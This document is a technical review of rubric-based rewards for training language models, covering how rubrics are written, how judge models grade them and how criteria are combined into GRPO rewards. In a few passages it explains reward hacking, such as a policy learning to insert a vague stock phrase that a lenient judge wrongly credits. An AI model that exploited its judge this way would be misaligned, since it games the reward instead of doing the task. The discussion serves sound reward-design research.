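The writer of a rubric must decide how closely to tie it to one task. *Appropriate Criteria* (Brookhart, 2018), a review of rubrics in higher education, gives the example of an essay on characterisation. With a generic rubric, the grader might check whether the student supports conclusions about a character with relevant evidence from the text. A task-specific rubric, the educators' term for an instance-specific one, would list the passages the student should have found and the conclusions to draw from them. *A Comparison of the Effects of Analytic and Holistic Rating Scale Types* (Carr, 2000) treats the difference between generic and task-specific rubrics as more a matter of degree than a strict division. This choice is separate from the one between analytic and holistic scoring.

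### The educators' case for generic rubrics

Educators mostly advise against tying a rubric to one task. Suskie (2023), who had reviewed the literature for a handbook chapter, writes that the experts she found all preferred generic rubrics. One reason, given in an earlier post (Suskie, 2016), is that teachers can't show students a task-specific rubric in advance because it may give away the correct response.

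James Popham, a former president of the American Educational Research Association, objected in *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997) to criteria that apply to only one task. Teachers can't plan lessons around such criteria, and pupils can't apply them to their next piece of work. In one of his examples, a test showed pupils a cross-section of a vacuum bottle and asked which materials people had to invent before such bottles could come into wide use. Every criterion in the rubric concerned that picture.

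Popham was just as critical of criteria that are too vague. He said, admittedly exaggerating, that teachers learn from some published rubrics only that really good responses are really good. He recommended three to five criteria, each describing a part of the skill, such as organising an essay, that teachers can teach and that matters in many tasks.

Brookhart mainly advises choosing criteria about quality, not about things a marker can count. If a rubric asks for three sources, students can list any three, so it should ask for a variety of relevant and credible ones. The wording should also describe the work. For example, one speech rubric calls a speaker's delivery "average", which doesn't help the speaker improve it.

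Brookhart compared 51 rubrics from 46 studies and found no relationship between a rubric's type and its reliability, validity or effect on learning. She suspects publication bias, since most of the studies reported good results. She classed only three of the rubrics as task-specific, which is too few to show much about how well that type works.

Most of these objections matter less when the learner is a language model. Usually only the judge sees the rubric, so the rubric can safely contain the answer. A language model can also write a new rubric for every prompt at little expense. Popham conceded that task-specific criteria make marking faster and help markers agree, and a reward should be both fast to compute and consistent. His worry that pupils will master the test instead of the skill still applies, although training on thousands of prompts with different rubrics should reduce that risk.

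### Writing from a reference answer

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, strong models write the rubrics, GPT-4o for medicine and o3-mini for science. Each model receives a question, a reference answer and instructions to write 7 to 20 items. It labels each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and gives it a weight. Every item must be self-contained, so that a judge can check it without specialist knowledge. The two collections each cover about 20,000 questions and average 7.5 items per question, so most rubrics must be close to the minimum length.

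One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full dose of 780 milliequivalents but recommends starting with about 150, because overcorrection is risky. The rubric makes both the formula and the figure of 150 essential. A judge without medical knowledge can check for that figure, but a different, equally cautious dose would fail the check. The rubric also counts the danger of overcorrection twice. An "important" item requires it as the reason for a partial dose, and a pitfall item penalises leaving it out.

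A pitfall criterion can easily be worded so that it rewards the mistake it describes. Gunjal and colleagues phrase pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so when they add up separate verdicts, a "yes" counts in the response's favour. But the pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric begins "Does not mention". Unless somebody rewrote it before scoring, a judge that correctly answered "yes" would reward the omission. In one comparison, removing the pitfalls made no difference to the trained model's score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this is because it's hard for a model to predict which mistakes will be common.

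A short reference answer gives the model less information to base its criteria on. For a question about boric acid, the whole reference answer is that it dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The model still wrote seven items, most of them about explanations requested in the question but missing from the reference answer. One item requires an explanation of "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers" that the model copied from the question.

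### Why a fixed list did worse

Gunjal and colleagues also trained a model with the same four criteria for every prompt. A response had to contain correct information, fully answer the question, be concise and meet the user's practical needs. This model did worse than one trained with prompt-specific rubrics. They attribute this to generic criteria missing both what a prompt requires and the common mistakes in responses to it. On the bicarbonate question, the judge has to work out the right dose to apply "contains correct information", whereas the specific rubric includes the dose.

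That explanation is plausible, but the specific rubrics also contained information from the reference answers, which the generic list lacked. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the judge having that information. A cleaner test would give the judge the reference answer along with the generic list.

The generic list is also coarse. Four equally weighted yes/no criteria allow only five different rewards, so many of the policy's responses to a prompt will tie, and GRPO can't learn from ties.

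*RubricRAG* (2026) provides separate evidence from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. Query-specific rubrics were better than coarser ones at picking a good human-written response over a bad one. However, the researchers produced the bad responses by giving a model randomly chosen rubrics. Such responses probably miss what the particular question needs, which is the kind of fault that specific rubrics are best at detecting.

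### Learning from flawed responses

Many prompts have no reference answer. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025), which introduced reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), tests two ways of writing checklists for such prompts. In the direct method, a model extracts a checklist from the instruction, but the checklist may only repeat the instruction as questions. In the candidate-based method, several models first write responses of varying quality. A larger model then lists all the ways such responses could fail, turns them into yes/no questions and gives each question an importance from 0 to 100.

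They wanted each checklist to follow from the instruction (natural) and cover most of what matters (comprehensive). They also wanted each item to be verifiable by a judge or program (objective) and to test only one thing (atomic). The table compares checklists from the two methods, rated manually on 50 easy instructions and by GPT-4o on 500.

| Property | Manual: direct | Manual: candidate-based | GPT-4o: direct | GPT-4o: candidate-based |
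| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomicity | 68.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Comprehensiveness | 74.0 | 82.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| Objectivity | 88.5 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
| Naturalness | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 85.1 |
| Preferred overall | 38.0% | 56.0% | 40.6% | 51.2% |

The manual ratings clearly favour the candidate-based method on atomicity and comprehensiveness. Viswanathan and colleagues say that GPT-4o's ratings show the same trends, but those ratings favour the other method on comprehensiveness. GPT-4o also gave both methods nearly perfect marks for atomicity, so its ratings barely reflect the largest difference in the manual ratings. The manual preference of 56% to 38% is 28 checklists against 19, a gap that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o's preference is smaller but is based on ten times as many instructions. Models trained on candidate-based checklists also did better on two of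 three instruction-following tests and about equally well on the third, which gives the method some further support.

The method can find only the failures that appear in its sample responses or that the larger model can infer from them. These responses came from models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. That suits a 7-billion-parameter policy, but a much stronger policy would make different mistakes.

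*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* also adds one generic item to every checklist, because early models learned to write overviews instead of the requested response. The item requires the response to address the request without irrelevant material and to use a tone that suits the context. These are two requirements, so the item isn't atomic, but combining specific and generic criteria is sensible.

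*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) derives criteria from preferences instead. A model receives a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, and writes criteria that explain the difference. These include hard rules stated in the prompt, such as a word limit, and unstated principles, such as sound reasoning. The same model then uses the rubric to judge the pair, and the researchers discard the rubric if the model picks the rejected response. They train a smaller model on the remaining rubrics to write criteria from a prompt alone.

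This filter checks whether a rubric predicts the preference, but not whether the preference was right. If the preferred response was merely longer, the criterion "gives a detailed explanation" would pass. Two reward models ranked the responses to the science and medical questions, although Liu and colleagues describe the labels as human preferences. The criteria for those questions may therefore describe what the reward models score highly.

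### Making rubrics harder at scale

In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated rubrics for about 110,000 prompts. They warn that writing criteria from the prompt alone causes "rubric drift", where the criteria become generic, invented or unrelated to what models actually write. They therefore start by giving the models that write the rubrics a sample response and principles for good criteria. A model then merges rubrics from several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, because each has its own blind spots. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) supports merging by citing evidence that one model's rubrics are consistent with each other but differ considerably from another model's.

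In the last step, a model makes the rubric harder by studying two of the highest-scoring responses and adding criteria that distinguish exceptional responses from excellent ones. This matters for GRPO because a criterion has no effect if all the responses to a prompt meet it, or if none do, since it then adds the same amount to every reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* samples 16 responses per prompt. If the policy meets a criterion 95% of the time, independently in each response, all 16 will meet it for about 44% of prompts (0.95¹⁶).

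Harder criteria aren't always better. Li and colleagues give the example of replacing "Is the code correct?" with a question about whether the code handles an edge case in O(n) time, meaning that its running time grows at most in proportion to the size of the input. The new question is more precise, but it combines two requirements, and a user with a short list may not care about running time. The original question also covered errors that the new one doesn't. RubricHub avoids this loss by keeping the basic criteria and adding the harder ones.

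The new rubrics did much better than older ones in a direct comparison. Li and colleagues took the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*, regenerated the rubrics and trained a 14-billion-parameter model on each version. The model scored 47.7 on HealthBench with the original rubrics and 62.1 with the new ones. We can't tell how much of the gain came from the three-step method, because the new rubrics also came from newer models and were probably much longer. RubricHub's medical rubrics average more than 30 criteria.

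### Who should write the rubric?

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics written by physicians with rubrics written by a model. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with each set of rubrics on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. It scored 34.8% with the physicians' rubrics, 35.9% with rubrics a model wrote from reference answers, and 32.0% with rubrics a model wrote without reference answers.

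The model's 1.1-point lead over the physicians is too small to mean much, because another run in the same paper, with what looks like the same set-up as the 35.9% run, scored 37.2%. Still, the physicians' rubrics should have had an advantage, since the test also used rubrics written by physicians. The fact that they didn't lead to a higher score suggests that a model with a good reference answer can replace physicians as rubric writers, at least for training a small model.

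Experts may still be needed. Clinicians had vetted HealthBench's ideal answers, so their knowledge presumably reached the model's rubrics through these reference answers. Rubrics written with the reference answers led to a score 3.9 points higher than rubrics written without them, which is a rough measure of how much that knowledge helped. A more capable model could make up part of the difference. Rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a score of 34.2%, almost the same as the physicians' rubrics. Model size alone was less useful, since rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did slightly better than those from a 32-billion-parameter one.

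Other evidence favours human writers more strongly. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites a test on 1,147 pairs of responses chosen for their difficulty, in which replacing model-written rubrics with human ones raised judges' accuracy by 27% on average. Giving the models more computing time to write rubrics did not close the gap. This needn't contradict the HealthBench result, since the test used only difficult pairs and measured how well judges chose between responses, not how well a model trained on the rubrics performed.

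*RubricBench* shows some of what models get wrong when they write criteria. Nearly 18% of the models' criteria were in the lowest category of necessity, a larger share than in the human rubrics. In one example, the user's request wasn't feasible, and the human rubric required the response to admit this. The model's rubric checked for things like particular software libraries, so a response that misleadingly looked complete was accepted. No method tested recovered more than 53.8% of the human criteria, and the one that reached that figure started from broad criteria that people had chosen.

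### Rewriting a vague criterion

Suppose a user who takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots, asks whether they can take ibuprofen every day for back pain. Taking both increases the risk of serious bleeding. A rubric writer might start with the criterion "explains the risks well" and then try to make it checkable.

| Version | Gain | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Explains the risks well" | Works for any medical question and can credit an explanation that nobody foresaw | Judges will differ over "well", and a "no" doesn't identify the problem |
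| "Mentions at least three risks" | Easy to check | Three minor side effects pass, even if bleeding isn't among them |
| "Says that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding, and advises asking a doctor or pharmacist first" | Requires what this user most needs to know | Works for one prompt, and a response that does only half gets nothing |
| Three separate items: the bleeding risk, the advice to ask first, and a warning sign such as black stools | Gives partial credit and identifies what is missing | Ignores clarity and emphasis, and triples the weight of risks if every item counts equally |

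The second version makes the mistake Brookhart warns about, since it counts risks regardless of their importance. The last version is close to what RLCF recommends. Its items are atomic and a judge with little medical knowledge can check them, but a response could put all three points in its tenth paragraph and still get full marks.

*Making Assessment Meaningful with Rubrics* (2024) quotes a test from the educator Grant Wiggins: if a student can score high on every criterion and still do the task badly, the criteria are wrong. For example, a response could mention the bleeding risk, list black stools as a warning sign, and advise asking a doctor, but then suggest trying the combination for a week in the meantime. It would meet all three items and still be dangerous. It would fail an absence-based criterion such as "does not suggest taking ibuprofen before getting advice".

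The writer could also add a broader item, "makes clear to the user that this combination could be dangerous for them". This brings back some of the judgement and disagreement that the checklist removed. How much to leave open depends partly on the judge. Shan and Shao cite work suggesting that smaller judges may need more precise criteria, while larger ones can handle broader wording. In the same work, "Ensure mathematical accuracy" became "The answer is 144, derived from perimeter 48" as the rubric developed during training. The precise wording loses little because the problem has one right answer. But a good warning about warfarin can take many forms, and the writer has to accept all of them while rejecting the response that suggests trying it for a week.

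## Choosing and testing the model that grades

Once the criteria exist, the developer has to decide how the judge will apply them. The judge can grade one criterion at a time or the whole list together, output a yes or no or a number, and grade each response once or many times. These choices affect both the cost of training and the errors in the reward.

### One criterion at a time or all at once

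*Autorubric* makes a separate call to the judge for every criterion, so that one verdict doesn't influence the next. This should weaken the halo effect but can't remove it, because the judge still reads the whole response each time. *Autorubric*'s tests don't compare separate calls with a single call, so they don't show how much separation helps.

Separate calls also cost more. *Rubrics as Rewards* uses 16 responses per prompt and 7.5 criteria per rubric, so a judge needs about 120 calls per prompt to grade each criterion separately, against 16 for rubric-guided overall scores. The difference in price is smaller, since the calls share most of their text and providers can cache it. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tried a method in between, where the judge answers "yes", "no" or "n/a" to every item on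 a checklist and then gives an overall verdict.

Numeric scores keep more detail than yes/no verdicts, but *Autorubric* cites evidence that judges may give almost everything the same mark, such as 3 out of 5, and return whole numbers even when asked for decimals. In the paper's own test on 100 invented chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap Google model, matched the yes/no reference label for factual accuracy 87% of the time. On four criteria graded on a scale, such as helpfulness, it matched the exact label only 38% to 58% of the time but came within one step 85% to 93% of the time.

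As with the German essay raters, raw percentages make agreement on the yes/no question look better than it is. Kappa was .64 for factual accuracy (the yes/no question) and .72 for naturalness (one of the graded criteria), although the two figures use different versions of kappa.

### Twenty-five scores and a program

RLCF, the method in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, combines several of these options. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores the response from 0 to 100 on each checklist item. RLCF samples 25 scores per item and averages them.

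Language models are poor at checking requirements such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three times. For these, a model also writes a small program, but only if it is highly confident that a program can check the requirement exactly. A pass counts as 100 and a fail as 0, and the system averages this with the judge's score. If the judge's 25 scores average 60 and the program finds only two Rs, the item gets 30.

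In one example, the prompt asks for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?". One response is correct, and the other jumbles fragments of several languages. Without a checklist, the judge gave both responses 100, and the program passed both. With the checklist, the same judge gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0. This example is hand-picked, but it shows how a judge and a program can each catch errors the other misses.

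With 25 samples per item, grading the training responses took 92 hours on eight H100 processors, while the training itself took about three hours. Reducing the number of samples to five cut the grading time to 40 hours. Models trained on the five-sample scores did about as well on two instruction-following tests, but their gains were less consistent on a third, FollowBench, especially when a prompt restricted the content or described a situation.

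Adding the programs to the judge helped one version of a model and hurt another. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met every constraint in 71.4% of FollowBench cases. Training raised this to 75.3% with the judge and programs together, 73.8% with the judge alone and 73.6% with the programs alone. When training started from the base version of the model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, the result was better without the programs (55.3%) than with them (51.7%).

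### Errors that averaging leaves

All 25 scores come from one judge reading one response, so averaging them reduces only the randomness between samples. If single scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard deviation falls to about 9 for an average of five scores and to 4 for an average of 25. The average still contains any mistake that the judge tends to repeat.

Taking a majority vote over several samples from the judge helps only on questions that the judge gets right more than half the time. Suppose a criterion requires a duration, and the judge accepts "for a while" in 80% of samples. A single verdict is then wrong 80% of the time, and a majority vote of five is wrong 94% of the time.

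*Autorubric* found little benefit from repeated judging. Taking a vote among three or five runs of the same model raised Gemini 3 Flash's exact agreement with the reference labels by at most 1.1 percentage points and lowered agreement for GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, by 2.0 to 4.1 points. The choice of model mattered far more. With a single run, Gemini matched 60.4% of the labels, GPT-5.4-nano 51.0% and Llama 3.1 8B 19.4%. Llama's kappa was about zero, which means its agreement with the labels was no better than chance.

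A panel of all three judges matched 57.1%, worse than Gemini alone. Pooling worked in the British study of 1936 with ten experienced teachers, whereas one of these three judges performed at about chance level. *Autorubric* tested each setup only once, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

### Does a rubric make a judge more accurate?

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2025) replaced broad ratings with yes/no checklists, which raised the average agreement between different judge models by 0.45 and made scores less variable. But judges can agree on a wrong answer, so accuracy needs a separate test.

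*Rubrics as Rewards* tests judges of several sizes on about 3,000 prompts from the medical benchmark HealthBench. For each prompt, the researchers took an answer that practitioners had approved and edited a copy to make it worse. The judges scored both answers from 1 to 10, with or without a rubric. With the rubric, judges of every size more often gave the approved answer the higher score, and small judges improved most. Rubrics that a model had written without reference answers also helped, but less.

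This is evidence for showing the judge a rubric, but not for marking each criterion separately, since the judge still gave one overall score. The best rubrics were also based on reference answers. If these were the approved answers themselves, as seems likely, the judge was comparing an approved answer with a worsened copy, using a rubric based on the approved one. A small judge that knows little medicine would gain most from such a rubric.

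The advantage for small judges also appeared in training. Depending on the judge, models scored between 0.250 and 0.279 when trained with rubric-guided judges and between 0.220 and 0.254 when trained with unaided ones. The biggest improvement, 0.047, came with the 7-billion-parameter judge. Rubrics narrowed the range of scores across judges only from 0.034 to 0.029, although the paper says they make the results more consistent.

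Furuhashi and colleagues found that checklists helped small judges much less. They tested eight judge models with checklists that GPT-4o wrote in six different ways. In the first task, the judges picked the better response in each of 885 pairs. Six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist, but checklists improved the small models' accuracy only slightly.

The researchers also tried using the checklist only when a judge's ten unaided verdicts on a case were inconsistent. This made a significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist method. When judges instead scored single responses from 1 to 5, it made no significant difference in any combination.

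The scoring task may have been a poor test, however. It had only 250 responses, and the three human experts who marked them agreed little with each other (correlations of .353 on the easier prompts and .519 on the harder ones), which limits how closely a judge could agree with them. Furuhashi and colleagues inspected items that lowered a judge's agreement with the human marks on this task, and over 85% of them seemed reasonable.

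The two studies are easier to reconcile if most of the benefit comes from information in the rubric. GPT-4o wrote the checklists without reference answers, so many of the items, such as "Are the suggestions in the response actionable and clear?", gave the judge little new information, unlike a rubric that states the correct dose.

Splitting a grading decision into sub-questions seems to add little accuracy when the judge is strong. *SESSE* (2026) builds sub-questions from a judge's mistakes on practice examples. On RewardBench, capable judges that used these questions did not differ significantly in accuracy from judges that reasoned step by step and gave one overall verdict. The questions took about 282 calls per example. They did worst on code and reasoning, since answering questions about a program can't replace running it. Their main benefit is that a person can inspect the separate votes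 to see why a response lost.

### Looking for what is missing

It also matters which text the judge splits into claims. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, asked judges whether a reference answer fully supported a response, partly supported it or did not support it. A correct but incomplete response counted as partly supported. In one version, the judge listed the claims in the response and checked each against the reference. In another, it listed the claims in the reference and checked whether the response covered them. In a third, it used a written standard without listing claims.

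The table shows accuracy on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that each have several correct answers. Of the 400 responses, 200 were copies of the reference and 200 contained only half of the answers.

| Judge | Lists claims in the response | No list | Lists claims in the reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% |

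A judge that approved everything would score 50%. Listing the claims in the response did worst because every claim in an incomplete answer can be true. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers this way, against 87% when it listed the claims in the reference. Listing the reference's claims used 28% to 29% more tokens (units of text) than using no list.

Zhang made the incomplete answers by cutting the list of correct answers in half, and the winning method checks for exactly this fault. On 60 responses that Zhang labelled by hand with a looser standard, listing the response's claims did slightly better than using no list. It also did at least as well as no list on common misconceptions, where the task is to notice a false claim.

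A rubric that only checks whether a response includes certain content resembles the list of claims in the reference. It should catch omissions well, but it will miss a false or dangerous statement that contradicts none of its criteria, such as the suggestion to try ibuprofen with warfarin for a week.

### Essay marks

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared five open-weight models with human essay markers. It measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached .60 on overall marks for essays by American pupils. When it marked aspects of an essay separately, it averaged only .32 across six aspects of essays by English learners and .41 across three aspects in another collection of learners' essays.

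The overall and separate marks belong to different essays, so the comparison isn't clean. Human marks also varied less on the six aspects than on the overall scale, which tends to lower kappa. Llama's harshness is a more interesting cause. On a five-point scale, Llama marked grammar 1.04 points lower on average than the human markers did.

We can estimate how much of the disagreement comes from the average difference between the two sets of marks. Quadratic weighted kappa equals 2c ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + b²), where c is the covariance of the two sets, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations and b is the average difference between them. Kucia and colleagues report everything except c, so we can solve for c and then recalculate kappa with b set to zero.

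| Aspect | Average difference from human marks | Reported kappa | Estimated kappa without the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohesion | −0.12 | .57 | .58 |
| Syntax | −0.48 | .41 | .54 |
| Vocabulary | −0.55 | .28 | .43 |
| Phraseology | −0.74 | .25 | .45 |
| Conventions | −1.05 | .22 | .52 |
| Grammar | −1.04 | .20 | .49 |

The last column is approximate because the reported figures are averages over two parts of the collection. Harshness seems to explain most of the gap between grammar and the overall mark. It matters a lot to a pupil who gets the mark, but it cancels out in GRPO. Correcting for harshness doesn't help in the other collection, where Llama's average marks for content and organisation were close to the human ones but kappa was only about .39.

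Replacing the bare scale in the instructions with a full description of each level raised kappa for the overall mark from .53 to .60 but lowered the average kappa for the six aspects from .32 to .24. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several aspects interfere with one another.

### Testing a judge before training

A direct way to test a judge is to have it grade the kind of responses it will grade in training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they planned to train, answer 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts from the training set. Each candidate judge marked every criterion as met or not met, and they compared these verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

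In the table, false credit means that the judge marked a criterion as met and the panel did not. False refusal is the reverse.

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | False credit, medicine | False credit, science | False refusal, medicine | False refusal, science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
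| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The three figures for each subject add up to 100%, so the error columns are shares of all verdicts, and the chance that an unmet criterion gets credit is higher than the figure in the table. For example, if half of the science criteria were unmet, GPT-4o-mini gave credit for about 40% of the unmet ones. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Qwen3-30B-A3B almost never refused credit wrongly, but only because it gave credit so freely.

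Results from one kind of marking may not carry over to another. GPT-OSS-120B looks excellent here, but it was one of the two worst essay markers in Kucia and colleagues' study, with kappas between .07 and .30 and marks up to 1.57 points too low on average. This is partly because harsh marking lowers kappa on a five-point scale, and a specific yes/no criterion leaves less room for harshness. The essay study also compared the model with people, while Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with other models.

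An easy way to improve a judge is to show it graded examples. In *Autorubric*, five examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7% on 819 yes/no decisions about college chemistry answers. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, had reached 86.8% after training on human grades. A developer who already has thousands of human grades on the same criteria may not need a large judge.

### Human agreement as a yardstick

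Language models on a grading panel can share mistakes, so someone has to check the panel's grades against human grades. HealthBench is useful for this because clinicians wrote its criteria, which number about 48,000, or roughly ten per conversation. A judge marks a response on each criterion for that conversation, and the marks are combined into an overall score and scores on five broad aspects.

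Mahmoud and colleagues used macro-F1 to measure how well each model on their panel agreed with human graders in medicine and science. For criteria marked "met", F1 combines the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of truly met criteria it finds. Macro-F1 averages this with the same figure for "not met", so a judge that always gives credit can't score above 50 out of 100. The three models scored 79.4 to 81.3, which Mahmoud and colleagues place within the range of agreement between human experts on HealthBench and a similar benchmark, PRBench.

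By this measure, the panel can stand in for an expert about as well as another expert could. This also means that a judge that agrees with the panel 92% of the time isn't necessarily right that often. Once a judge agrees with physicians about as often as they agree with each other, comparing it with individual physicians can't show whether it is still improving.

### Why false credit is worse than false refusal

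*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* cites earlier research finding that wrongly giving credit often harms reinforcement learning more than wrongly withholding it. The burn advice from the beginning shows why. Suppose the policy writes four responses and the criterion is "explains when to see a doctor". The first says to see one if the burn blisters or is larger than your hand. The second ends with "seek help if needed", and the other two don't mention it. The correct marks are 1, 0, 0 and 0.

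If the judge wrongly refuses credit to the first response, all four get 0 and the criterion has no effect on this update. If it wrongly gives credit to the second, "seek help if needed" earns as much as real advice. That line is easier to write and fits almost any question, so the policy can learn to add it everywhere, which would make the judge's error more common as training goes on.

A judge that wrongly denies credit can also train the policy to do the wrong thing. For example, if the judge gives credit for advice to see a doctor only when it is worded as a stock phrase, the policy will learn to use that phrase. If the judge gives every response full marks, the policy learns nothing because all the responses get the same score.

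A test set should include responses that nearly meet a criterion, such as ones that do only half of what it requires, because Mahmoud and colleagues found that both weak and strong judges often give credit for these. The judge also needs to notice when a response contains too much, not just too little. In *Autorubric*'s test, Gemini 3 Flash recognised 70% of the responses that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long.

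### Comparing answers to the same question

GRPO needs a judge that can rank responses to the same prompt. Two judges can agree well overall even if one of them does this poorly, because some prompts are harder than others and both judges will give low scores to most answers to a hard prompt.

In *Autorubric*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash marked reports from three research systems on 65 questions, using 931 criteria. The two graders agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of .53. They agreed more consistently about which questions were hard than about which system was best, and only Claude's marks showed a significant difference between the top two systems. They disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% of those about depth or listing items.

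The judge that scores best on a test comparing pairs of responses may not be the best one for training. On RewardBench, RLCF's checklist scores were less accurate than the reward model ArmoRM at identifying the better response in three of four categories, including safety (71.4% against 90.5%). Yet the model trained on checklist scores followed instructions better than the one trained on ArmoRM's preferences. Developers can use such tests to reject a bad judge, but choosing between two good ones may require a short training run with each.

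## Combining the criteria into one reward

GRPO needs a single number for each response, but a judge that grades criteria separately produces a list of verdicts. The usual way to combine them is a weighted average. If v is 1 for a criterion that the response meets and 0 for one that it misses, and w is the criterion's weight, then:

reward = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so a rubric with 30 criteria doesn't produce bigger rewards than one with five. A judge that gives half credit can set a criterion's score v to 0.5. *Rubrics as Rewards* calls this weighted average explicit aggregation and sets the weights by hand, at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall.

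### Scoring mistakes

A developer can score a pitfall, such as recommending butter for a burn, by subtracting its weight when the response makes the mistake or by adding its weight when the response avoids it. *Rubrics as Rewards* uses the second method. At a weight of 0.9, the first method gives 0 for avoiding the mistake and −0.9 for making it, and the second gives 0.9 and 0. The choice makes no difference within a GRPO group, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction removes the constant 0.9 difference between the methods, and the division removes any difference in scale that arises if they normalize the total score by different amounts.

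The choice does matter to anyone who reads the scores. Under the first method, rewards can fall below zero, and a developer who replaces negative rewards with zero creates ties between bad responses. Under the second, a reply with no advice still gets credit for not recommending butter.

Negative weights can also make the divisor too small. The bicarbonate rubric discussed earlier has numerical weights of 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 3 and −1, which sum to 21. A response that earned all 22 positive points and made no mistake would score 1.05 rather than 1. *Rubrics as Rewards* avoided this by training with the category labels instead, but that changed the balance between criteria. The rubric-writing model was instructed to give a pitfall −1 or −2 and an essential criterion 5, whereas in training a pitfall counted almost as much as an essential criterion.

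*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a separate instruction for pitfalls. The judge reports whether the mistake is present, and the program then reverses the verdict, so the judge doesn't have to work out whether "yes" to a negatively worded criterion is good or bad.

### Four replies about a burn

Suppose a rubric for the burn question has five criteria, and the policy writes four replies. B is the original reply, which doesn't say when to see a doctor. A says when to see one but gives less detail, C includes everything, and D only sympathises.

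| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advises cool running water (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explains when to see a doctor (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Gives a duration (important) | 0.7 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Suggests a loose covering (optional) | 0.3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does not recommend butter or ice (pitfall) | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
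| Points out of 3.9 | | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 0.9 |

A and B tie because the duration and the covering together are worth as much as the advice about doctors. This is an unintended result of choosing 0.7 and 0.3 as weights.

The next table shows the rewards under four rules, with advantages in brackets. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

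| Rule | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted average | 0.74 (+0.23) | 0.74 (+0.23) | 1.00 (+1.15) | 0.23 (−1.61) |
| Equal weights | 0.60 (−0.17) | 0.80 (+0.51) | 1.00 (+1.18) | 0.20 (−1.52) |
| Veto: 0 if an essential is missing, otherwise the weighted average | 0.74 (+0.69) | 0 (−0.98) | 1.00 (+1.27) | 0 (−0.98) |
| All-or-nothing | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) | 1.00 (+1.73) | 0 (−0.58) |

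Training with the weighted average reinforces A and B equally. Training with equal weights reinforces B and discourages A, the shorter reply with both essentials. Training with the veto reinforces A and discourages B, but the veto also scores B's useful advice no higher than D's sympathy. All-or-nothing scoring reinforces only C.

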